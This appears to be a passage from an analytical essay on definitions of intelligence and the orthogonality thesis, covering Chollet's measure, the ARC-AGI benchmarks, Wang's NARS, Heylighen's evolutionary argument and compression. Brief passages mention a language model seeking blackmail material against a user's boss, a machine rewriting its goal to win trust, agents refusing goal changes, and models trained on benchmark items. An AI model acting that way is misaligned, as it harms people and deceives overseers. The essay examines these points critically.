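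Miller and colleagues therefore accept that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment, but they reject the claim that every environment allows more or less any combination. They don't dispute that an AGI could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Their examples also count against the charge that the thesis is true by stipulation. More competition can change which goals last without changing what "intelligence" means, so the definition cannot have settled which goals last.

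### From possible goals to likely ones

Geraschenko makes a different complaint, that people defend a weak version of the thesis and then rely on a strong one, perhaps without noticing the switch. The weak version, which he calls "true-but-useless", covers only the goals that powerful agents can have, so it is a tautology. The strong version, which he calls "useful-but-implausible", covers every goal that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, and he thinks it is probably false.

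For example, someone might argue that an intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and then conclude that a superintelligence would probably have equally alien goals. The word "orthogonal" makes this mistake easier to make, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. But Bostrom's thesis would be consistent with a world where 999 of 1,000 superintelligences care about human welfare and one wants paperclips, or with the reverse.

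In a discussion of *orthogonality is expensive*, one participant says the thesis is trivially true if it requires only that an AGI with a given goal be physically possible, but that this doesn't show that all goals are equally likely. The participant is right about likelihood but too quick to call the thesis trivial, because highly intelligent paperclip-makers are physically impossible in the crystal world.

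Defenders can reply that even the modest claim is useful if some people deny it. *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers Nora Belrose, who called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". The post argues that without the thesis, someone might rush to build an AGI, believing it would discover and achieve the meaning of life. Yudkowsky once argued this way before changing his mind. Armstrong also cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. The modest claim is therefore a useful warning against assuming that a superintelligence will be good, but it can't establish how likely a bad one is.

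Estimating that likelihood requires evidence about how minds develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence and values are inseparable, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A definition can't rule out this kind of connection. But the connection offers limited reassurance, because one organism's needs can conflict with another's and machines may not develop as organisms do.

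*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers goal misgeneralization, in which an AI that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. One example is a system that collects keys and ignores the chests they are meant to open. The paper argues that no known case comes close to the kind of failure that would lead to catastrophe, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from systems well short of superintelligence. The paper also points out that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. That is less reassuring, because the imagined paperclip maximizer would keep making paperclips even though it too could explain what is wrong with its goal.

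## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Goal-relative definitions measure how well a system succeeds, but not how much knowledge and practice it needed first. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a definition that takes both into account: intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and end up playing a game equally well. If one needed centuries of practice and the other an afternoon, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

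### Why skill is not enough

Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task, either by building knowledge into a system or by giving it more training. Deep Blue, which relied on built-in knowledge, beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its makers learned from building it was much use beyond similar board games. OpenAI Five, which relied on training, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

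In humans, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Chollet finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. "Achieving goals" emphasizes skill at particular tasks, while "a wide range of environments" emphasizes generality and adaptation. He objects to measuring skill alone, and he doesn't think adding more tasks solves the problem if developers know the tasks in advance. An agent with the answers to many simple environments built in would do well on Legg and Hutter's measure but badly on his.

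Chollet also rejects their attempt to rank every system on one absolute scale. Human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but much worse at finding the longest. He concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify a scope, or range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans.

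### The formula

In simplified form, each task in the scope adds this amount to a system's score:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The terms have the following meanings:

- Value is how much the person measuring intelligence cares about the task.
- Skill is how well the system's finished solution scores in new situations.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of a good solution is still missing if one has only the system's starting knowledge and the simplest solution that worked in training. It ranges from 0 to 1.
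- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains at the start. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed.

The score is the average over the tasks. The full formula also allows for the different ways training might go, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower. Chollet defines the last three terms using the length of the shortest program that produces a solution. This length is Legg and Hutter's K, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

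Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both points is that only positive numbers are "true". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

As a worked example of the whole formula, suppose three systems all reach a skill of 0.9 at operating an unfamiliar staple-making machine, a task with a value of 1. A fast learner needs 10 practice runs and a slow learner needs 100. For both, each run contains 0.08 of relevant information that the learner has not yet absorbed. The third system has a complete solution built in.

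| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.055 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one. The slow learner's experience adds up to more than 1 because the formula counts information again each time the learner fails to take it in. Another 90 runs wouldn't lower the fast learner's score, because they would contain nothing new to it. The pre-programmed system needs no practice but scores zero, because the task doesn't require it to adapt.

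Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills differs from the everyday idea. Under his definition, a retired judge who has become slow to learn new things would count as less intelligent, even if her judgement were as good as ever. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet says his definition leaves out some facets of intelligence, and offers it as a useful target for research.

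### Where the goal comes from

In Chollet's set-up, every task has a scoring function that gives each response a number. The intelligent system (IS) produces a "skill program", such as a program for playing one particular game, and uses feedback to improve it. Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to produce programs that score well. He adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal."

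The definition therefore measures how efficiently a system learns to meet a standard that it did not choose. This is a version of the any-goal reading that counts the efficiency of learning as well as the result. Chollet assumes that the system cares about the reward, so the problem of agents that don't care about it doesn't arise.

The formula reflects the examiner's values, because the examiner assigns a value to each task. Chollet calls the choice of one scope over another "entirely subjective", and suggests that anyone measuring human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. But these values apply to tasks, not to the system's final goals. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips could still learn medicine faster than any student, for example to keep its factory workers healthy.

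A critic of the orthogonality thesis might find more support in what Chollet says about curiosity. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible. The child would be badly prepared for life, because children need to learn things that seem useless at the time, and often do so out of curiosity. If efficient learners have to be curious, that may limit what they can want, but only weakly. A paperclip maximizer that expects unfamiliar problems has a reason to learn widely, and an agent that enjoys learning for its own sake could also want paperclips.

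### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. In each of its 1,000 tasks, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or pick out the most common shape. The test-taker then sees one more starting grid and has three attempts to draw the result. The tasks require only the basic knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about things like objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Some tasks are secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

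ARC does not calculate the formula. Chollet acknowledged that the test does not quantify generalization difficulty, and that nobody had established whether success on it predicts success at anything else. ARC has also become less effective at preventing models from scoring well through extensive training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the latest version, argues that leading AI models have probably trained on large numbers of similar tasks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's number-to-colour mapping, although the instructions mentioned neither the mapping nor the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the original ARC format but used harder tasks, which take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

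ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the single puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time. The games come with no instructions or stated objective, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what ends a level. The prompt given to AI models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but does not define winning.

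Scoring uses the number of actions a player takes as a proxy for how much experience the player needs. The AI's score for a level is the human baseline divided by the AI's number of actions, then squared, with a cap on the credit for beating humans. If a typical good human player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten completed.

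The best scores rose quickly during 2026. All the scores below are for a set of 55 games that the public cannot see.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No harness, as rescored in April | 0.50% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official leaderboard | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

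A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used in September. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Strands Agents, which develops software for AI agents, self-reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

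The 62.7% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with earlier scores. But the 99.9% also reflects Astra's own ability, because the Provider Adapter doesn't tell Astra how to win. Astra could apparently already work out the games but was losing track of what it had worked out.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it uses actions efficiently, but Chollet's formula also counts priors, and the benchmark does not adjust for what a model learned in training or count reasoning as an action. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

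Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested people may come to see Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", partly because the games, unlike the real world, have "closed-ended mechanics and goals".

### Inferring a goal and judging it

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the benchmark tests, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions, guided partly by the agent's "own intrinsic drive". That sounds like choosing one's own goals. If the benchmark measured that, Astra's score would suggest that machines are already good at it.

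The benchmark measures something narrower, which is whether a player can discover the goal the designer chose. Suppose a game contains some coloured blocks, and a level ends when they form a ring. A player who would rather arrange them in a spiral gets no credit for it, however good the reasons. The designer's choice is a fact that the player can check by making a ring and seeing whether the level ends. The game doesn't test whether the player can judge if rings are worth making, and no move could settle that. In September, ARC Prize described goal-setting as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards", which fits the test better.

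People can be able to work out what someone wants without using the ability to judge whether it is worth wanting, and vice versa. A detective may work out what a poisoner wanted without thinking it worth wanting. A clerk may become good at guessing what the boss wants and never ask whether it should be done. Russell's proposed machine, which tries to learn its owner's preferences and satisfy them, is like the clerk.

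The human players in the ARC-AGI-3 study also show that winning a game doesn't require valuing its objective. They received at least $115 for a session and $5 for each game they completed, so a player could pursue a game's objective only for the money. Motivation can also distort human results. A few players rushed through the games, often abandoning hard ones to try more easy ones, and the researchers excluded their sessions because they seemed to have misunderstood the payments.

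Skill at inferring goals may help an agent reflect on its own final goals, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do so. It is plausible that giving up a mistaken idea about a game's objective takes some of the flexibility needed to give up a bad goal, and that judging a goal well requires understanding it. But a player gives up the idea because the evidence shows that the designer intended a different objective, not because the supposed objective would be a bad one.

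It would be hard to make the benchmark test how well a player judges goals. Designers could include games in which winning destroys something valuable, and reward players who refuse to win. But the designers would already have decided which goals deserve refusal, and a player with no opinion of its own could learn that stopping earns points in these games. The test would again measure how well the player had worked out what the designers wanted.

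### The four test systems

The imagined chess program scores close to zero under Chollet's definition because it only plays chess and never acquires another skill. Chollet would also be unimpressed by a program that played a thousand games equally well if its programmers had built in each skill. Whatever produced the chess program might be intelligent, especially if it could produce programs for unfamiliar games just as easily.

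The aimless predictor's score depends on how it came to be accurate. If it can make good forecasts about an unfamiliar kind of event after seeing a few examples, it is highly intelligent at forecasting tasks, and its lack of goals doesn't matter. It might do well on ARC-AGI-1, where predicting the next grid is the whole task. It would score zero on ARC-AGI-3 because it never takes an action. It could play only as part of a larger system that used its predictions to choose moves.

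Chollet's formula assumes that the maximizer and the reviser are both trying to score well, so they count as equally intelligent if they learn equally quickly. But either might do badly on ARC-AGI-3 if it saw no reason to play.

An examiner who thought the reviser deserved a higher score could add a task to the scope, such as writing an assessment of whether a given goal is worth having. The task would need a scoring function, so the examiner would have to decide what makes an assessment good. The maximizer understands how people come to doubt their goals, so it could quickly learn to write assessments that scored well. It would keep making paperclips even after writing a high-scoring assessment that condemned making them endlessly.

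## Intelligence as adaptation

Chollet's formula assumes that a system is trying to score well on a task set by someone else. Pei Wang, who first proposed his definition in 1995, defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". His definition also concerns learning, but it mentions neither tasks nor scores.

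### What the definition requires

The phrase "information-processing system" covers people, animals, groups, computers and any intelligent aliens. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can afford to run that procedure. A program that sorts a list usually has both, so Wang doesn't think sorting takes intelligence. An intelligent system normally works under three conditions:

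- It is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to manage them.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- It is open. Nothing restricts what it may learn or what others may ask it to do, even if this conflicts with its beliefs or exceeds its skills.

A courier in a busy city meets all three conditions. She has one van, new orders come in while she is driving, and a customer may ask for something nobody has asked for before. She can't work out the best route because she doesn't know which roads will close and has no time to compare every option.

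In Wang's sense, a system adapts when it uses past experience to predict what is coming and to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. This happens within one system's lifetime, so a species that evolves thicker fur doesn't qualify. An attempt counts as adaptation whether or not it succeeds. If a courier has learned that a certain bridge is always clear at eight o'clock, planning her route over it is adaptive, even on a morning when the bridge is closed and a courier who has learned nothing arrives first.

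For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", as with instinct in animals and ordinary computation in machines. Instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence when the environment changes little, and neither works when nothing is predictable.

### Why Wang prefers adaptation to problem-solving

Wang's main complaint about defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve is that nobody can say which problems should count. If all problems count, every computer program is AI. If the list includes only problems that humans alone can solve, each one drops off as soon as a computer solves it. He adds that people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem, even when it works perfectly.

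AIXI, which gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, does roughly that, using unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter consider it unnecessary or wrong to include resource limits in a definition, because people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. His argument is stronger, since finishing a crossword wouldn't impress anyone if it took a thousand years. He thinks Legg and Hutter are working on a different problem, not that their definition is wrong.

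Wang's choice also affects what "superintelligence" can mean. If intelligence consists of solving problems, machines can become superintelligent by solving more of them than people can. But if it consists of following certain principles, anyone who builds an intelligent machine must already understand them. Wang argues that such a machine might be better than people at solving some problems but would remain comprehensible. This is only partly reassuring, because he also says that an intelligent machine's behaviour depends on its experience, so people could understand exactly how it learns without knowing what goals it has acquired.

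In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's paper. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined only intelligence, not AI. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, described Wang's paper as a case for one working definition and its accompanying research project. Sutton objected to the absence of goals from Wang's definition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin argued for giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which they thought would also bring Wang's research closer to work on deep reinforcement learning.

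Crosby and Shevlin's suggestion points to a gap in Wang's account. Wang focuses on attempts, so a courier whose customers all lie about their addresses sensibly counts as unlucky rather than stupid. But if two couriers have the same experience and adjust to it differently, it is hard to say which has adapted better without some idea of what the adjustments are supposed to achieve.

### Whether adaptation needs a goal

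A change counts as adaptation only relative to a goal. A burglar who learns to get past a new alarm has adapted to it. One who gives up burglary has also changed, but whether he has adapted depends on what he was trying to do.

Wang does not judge adaptation by survival, the obvious standard in biology. A missile's guidance system that learned from each gust of wind how to hit its target would be adapting, even though hitting the target would destroy it.

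A system could also count as adapting if it brings its beliefs into line with the evidence, and the aimless predictor could do this as well as any other system. However, a finite system has to ignore nearly all the evidence available to it, such as the number of leaves on each tree it passes. The aim of matching the evidence doesn't determine which evidence is worth its time.

In Wang's account, the system's tasks determine this. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes a system as organizing itself to behave in the way most likely to achieve its current goals. So although his definition doesn't mention goals, nobody can apply it without them, which somewhat weakens Sutton's objection. Wang uses "goal" broadly, and in his informal sense even answering a question achieves one. The aimless predictor would therefore have a goal whenever someone asked it for a forecast.

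Wang's definition does not limit what goals a system can have. The system's first goals come from outside, and the system has no general way to restrict their content. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he concludes that intelligence is "morally neutral", meaning neither decent nor evil by nature. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, although Wang starts from a definition that leaves goals out.

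### How goals drift in Wang's own system

Wang designed a program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), around his definition. In the course notes *Artificial General Intelligence*, he objects that AI researchers usually describe a goal as certain, static and complete. NARS has many goals at once, and they conflict with each other and change over time.

People give NARS its original goals, and it derives others from them. If it has goal A and a belief that B would lead to A, it raises B's "desire-value", which measures how desirable B is in light of all the goals it has considered. It pursues B only if this value becomes high enough, because B might undermine a more important goal.

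Once B is a goal, NARS processes it independently of A. This can lead to what Wang calls "goal alienation", an idea he traces to the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 writing on the "functional autonomy" of motives. For example, suppose a system of this kind runs a factory, and its original goal is to make paperclips. It believes that happy suppliers deliver more wire, so it comes to want them to be happy. Years later the factory makes its own wire, but the system has forgotten why it cared about the suppliers and keeps sending them presents. It might even close the factory if they asked, because derived goals can override original ones.

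Wang gives two reasons for letting a system keep a derived goal after the original goal has lapsed. A system with limited memory can't keep track of where all its goals came from, and the derived goal is often worth keeping because it may serve other goals later. He thinks the same process explains why people enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served.

In Bostrom's terms, an instrumental goal has become a final one, which makes it doubtful that a finite mind would keep a single final goal forever. Bostrom expects an agent to refuse to change its final goal, but the factory's system never faced that choice. It lost track of its reasons, unlike the machine Miller and colleagues describe, which deliberately rewrites its goal to win trust.

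A system that foresaw the problem could, for example, check once a year whether the goals that used the most resources still served the original one. Wang argues that a system limited to goals it could prove consistent with the original ones would have no intelligence, and that banning alienation would mean banning intelligence. That seems too strong, because a yearly check requires no proofs and would probably stop the presents. NARS also has inference rules that experience doesn't change, so Wang accepts that some parts of an intelligent system can stay fixed, and he hasn't shown that a goal couldn't be one of them.

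Alienation doesn't favour good goals over bad ones either. Wang warns that benign original goals can lead to evil results, so he doubts that "super goals" such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would be enough to control a machine. He thinks the machine's experience matters just as much. A machine built to cure diseases might need paperclips for its records and later pursue them for their own sake. Goal alienation is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep its goal, but not to doubt that it could have almost any goal in the first place.

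### The evolutionary argument

Wang treats values as independent of intelligence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values in this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, and it dies if the process stops. Some conditions help this process and others threaten it, which is the origin of the distinction between good and bad.
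2. Natural selection has given organisms internal substitutes for itself, which Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More advanced selectors look further ahead, as when an animal avoids a thorn bush because it expects pain.
3. The selectors shape what an organism knows as well as what it prefers. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, and a foul smell is also a prediction of illness.
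4. Any intelligent agent needs such a filter because it can't consider everything. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in some 4 × 10^88 ways. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^2000 possible versions. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.
5. An agent that built a neutral picture of the world and then consulted a separate goal would have no filter, and the possibilities would overwhelm it. The separation that the orthogonality thesis assumes is therefore unrealistic.

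Heylighen thinks large language models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge. He says there is zero probability that such a model would suggest human flesh as a raw material if asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production.

One reply is that the way intelligence evolved doesn't limit how people can build it. Wang makes a similar point about copying the brain, saying that "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are different engineering goals. Heylighen himself holds that language models show remarkable intelligence but have no inherent values or drive to survive. If he is right, at least some kinds of intelligence don't need the drives that produced ours.

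The frame problem is harder to dismiss, because it affects machines as well as animals. It is a good reason to think an intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant. But a goal like making paperclips could determine what is relevant. Chess programs concentrate on promising moves instead of examining 10^88 games, and a move is promising only if it helps to win.

Heylighen answers that such shortcuts usually work in only one field. In his own account, however, an organism's countless selectors all stand in for a single value, fitness, and together they produce flexible behaviour. A machine's countless selectors could likewise stand in for the number of paperclips. Heylighen also objects that a maximizer could never list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots. But human factory managers can't either, and a dangerous machine would only have to plan better than they do.

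Heylighen's claim about language models is also weaker than it seems. He acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends guardrails against this. If models can come up with blackmail, the values they absorb from human writing don't filter out every harmful plan. His argument is more persuasive about what is likely. Machines that learn mostly from people may well pick up many human concerns, which would make such training unlikely to produce a pure paperclip maximizer. This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis.

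### Open-ended intelligence

Heylighen's organisms and Wang's program both start with something to pursue. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, ask where agents and their goals come from. They criticize Legg and Hutter's definition for assuming that an agent, an environment and a goal already exist. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of the problems that the agent will later solve.

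They call this process "open-ended intelligence". For example, suppose five strangers at a bus stop start complaining about the service. They meet again, begin sharing lifts, and two years later are running a small bus company. None of them wanted to start a company at first. The company and its goals took shape together.

Weinbaum and Veitas describe setting a goal as "symmetry-breaking". No outcome is better than any other for an agent until it has a goal, which gives it a perspective from which it can act intelligently. They argue that a universal goal containing every possible goal would be absurd, because whatever helped with one part would harm another. This is a good reason to think that any actual agent needs some goals rather than others, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's measure, in which an agent faces one environment at a time.

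They concede that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", so it does badly on Carnap's requirement of exactness. They offer it as a complement to the usual definitions.

Open-ended intelligence does not clearly contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even though an agent's abilities and goals could depend on each other if they form together. Nothing in the process favours good goals, and in some circumstances it might produce an agent that aims to make paperclips. The comparison with symmetry-breaking also fits the thesis fairly well, because a pencil balanced on its point could fall in any direction.

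### The maximizer and the reviser

Wang thinks one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring more forms of knowledge, reorganizing it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. The paperclip maximizer could do all of this just as well as the reviser. It could learn new sciences and drop any method that stopped working. Wang would probably doubt that the maximizer could exist, because it would have to keep its final goal forever with finite resources, but this doubt doesn't bear on how intelligent it would be.

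It is less clear whether the reviser should be considered more intelligent for changing its goal. A system that finds it can't make paperclips and turns to staples has adapted to its circumstances. But the reviser may give up paperclips while production is going perfectly, because it has concluded that they are pointless. It hasn't learned from experience that its methods fail, so Wang's definition gives no clear reason to call this adaptation. This also differs from goal alienation, in which a system acquires a new final goal without judging the old one.

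Heylighen thinks an obsession with one goal makes an agent less creative and less adaptable, so he would favour the reviser if it had many values that kept each other in check. But the two imagined systems have the same abilities, so to rank the maximizer lower he would have to argue that no such machine could exist. That argument depends on the frame problem rather than on how anyone defines intelligence.

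Of these ideas, open-ended intelligence is the most favourable to the reviser, because the reviser's goals are still forming while the maximizer's are settled. But a reviser that started out in medical research and persuaded itself to make paperclips instead would rate just as highly by this standard.

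## Intelligence as prediction or compression

Defining intelligence as the ability to predict seems to avoid goals better than Wang's definition does, since a system with no goals could still predict accurately and so count as highly intelligent. Some researchers instead define intelligence as the ability to compress information, which means storing it in less space without losing any. The two abilities are closely related, because one can turn any good predictor into a good compressor, and vice versa.

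### How prediction saves space

Suppose someone wants to store a town's weather record using only 0s and 1s. If there are four kinds of day, a simple code uses two bits for each. A forecaster who knows the local climate can save space by giving common weather a shorter code:

| Weather | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
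| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

An event with probability p should take about −log₂(p) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. The size of the file therefore measures how good the predictions were. If the probabilities in the table are right, 1,000 days take about 1,750 bits instead of 2,000. A forecaster who mixed up sun and snow would give sun three bits and snow one, and would need about 2,500 bits.

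This code wastes space when one outcome is very likely, because each day takes at least one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this by turning the entire record into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose each day has a 90% chance of sun. The first sunny day narrows the range to between 0 and 0.9, the second to between 0 and 0.81, and ten in a row to between 0 and about 0.35. The computer then stores all ten days as a binary number from that range, using no more than three bits. Another computer with the same predictor can recover the record by working out which days lead to a range containing that number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that the result is always within two bits of the ideal length, apart from tiny rounding errors.

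Conversely, a compressor can be used to make predictions. If adding "e" to a text makes the compressed file two bits longer and adding "z" makes it ten bits longer, the compressor in effect gives "e" a probability of 1/4 and "z" about 1/1,000.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is also, up to a constant factor, the average number of bits needed to store each token, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

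### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, set up a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia. The prize fund is now €500,000, and the text is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. An entrant's program must restore the text perfectly, and its size is added to that of the compressed file, because otherwise the entrant could hide a copy of the text inside the program.

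The prize is based on the idea that compressing an encyclopedia very well takes knowledge. A program that detects only repeated phrases can save some space. One that also contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France can save more when it reaches the word "Paris", and one that could predict an argument's conclusion from its premises could store that conclusion in less space. AIXI relies on the same principle, but it also needs a reward to choose actions, whereas entrants for the prize only have to build a predictor.

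### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested language models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale photographs and recorded speech. The largest, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
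|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, a conventional program | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its own size | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

Chinchilla compressed all three better than LZMA2 did, and better than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.) The small model compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the other files. Like the imagined chess program, it is skilled in only one field.

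Chinchilla would do very badly under the Hutter Prize's rules, because the model takes up about 140 times as much space as the text it compresses. Its size would matter much less if it had to compress thousands of gigabytes.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They compared 31 models from different organizations on 12 benchmarks. For each area, they measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent text that was unlikely to be in its training data. Overall, models that needed fewer bits nearly always scored higher (the correlation was −0.93), and a straight line predicted scores from bits per character with a typical error of about three percentage points.

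The relationship was much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, such as between compression of computer code and scores on general knowledge. The mathematics results exclude one family of models because it had probably trained on some of the test questions, which raised its scores above what its compression predicted.

A later study, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern for code. It tested newer coding models on writing, explaining and repairing code in several programming languages. Some models knew the answers but gave them in the wrong format, so the researchers first trained every model briefly on format. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, which means that a given reduction in bits per character multiplied a model's score by a roughly constant factor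 instead of adding a constant number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was part of this curve.

These studies are good evidence that compression and problem-solving go together in language models, but weaker evidence that intelligence *is* compression, because both measured intelligence by success at tasks. Huang and colleagues say they follow Legg and Hutter's definition in doing so. If compression had not matched the benchmark scores, they would presumably have concluded that it was a poor measure of intelligence.

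Another objection is that a .zip program compresses text without understanding it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even such a program is sensitive to some structure in the text. It argues that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood", and that the astronomer Tycho Brahe's compression differed from a stenographer's because it gave him more predictive power. The reply is convincing, but it means that a measure of understanding has to include what the compressor can predict as well as how much it compresses.

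### Models and oracles without goals

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that such a model has no goals of its own. He compares it to a map, since the same map can help a general plan an attack or a trader sell goods. He thinks that in people the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, learns the model, while older parts supply drives such as hunger. A machine could have the equivalent of a neocortex without the drives.

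Hawkins's claim that a model of the world, like a map, has no goals is more convincing for a finished model than for the system that learns it. A mapmaker has to decide which coast to visit next. Hawkins thinks that brains also learn through movement, for example when a person runs a finger around a cup. A machine that learns this way needs some rule for where to look, such as exploring wherever its predictions have been worst. On most accounts, that rule would give the machine a goal, though a very modest one.

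In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of an early version of GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues object to Legg and Hutter's definition because it excludes systems that answer questions or perform complex tasks without any goals of their own. They imagine a brilliant oracle that has no preferences but can give accurate and useful information on any subject.

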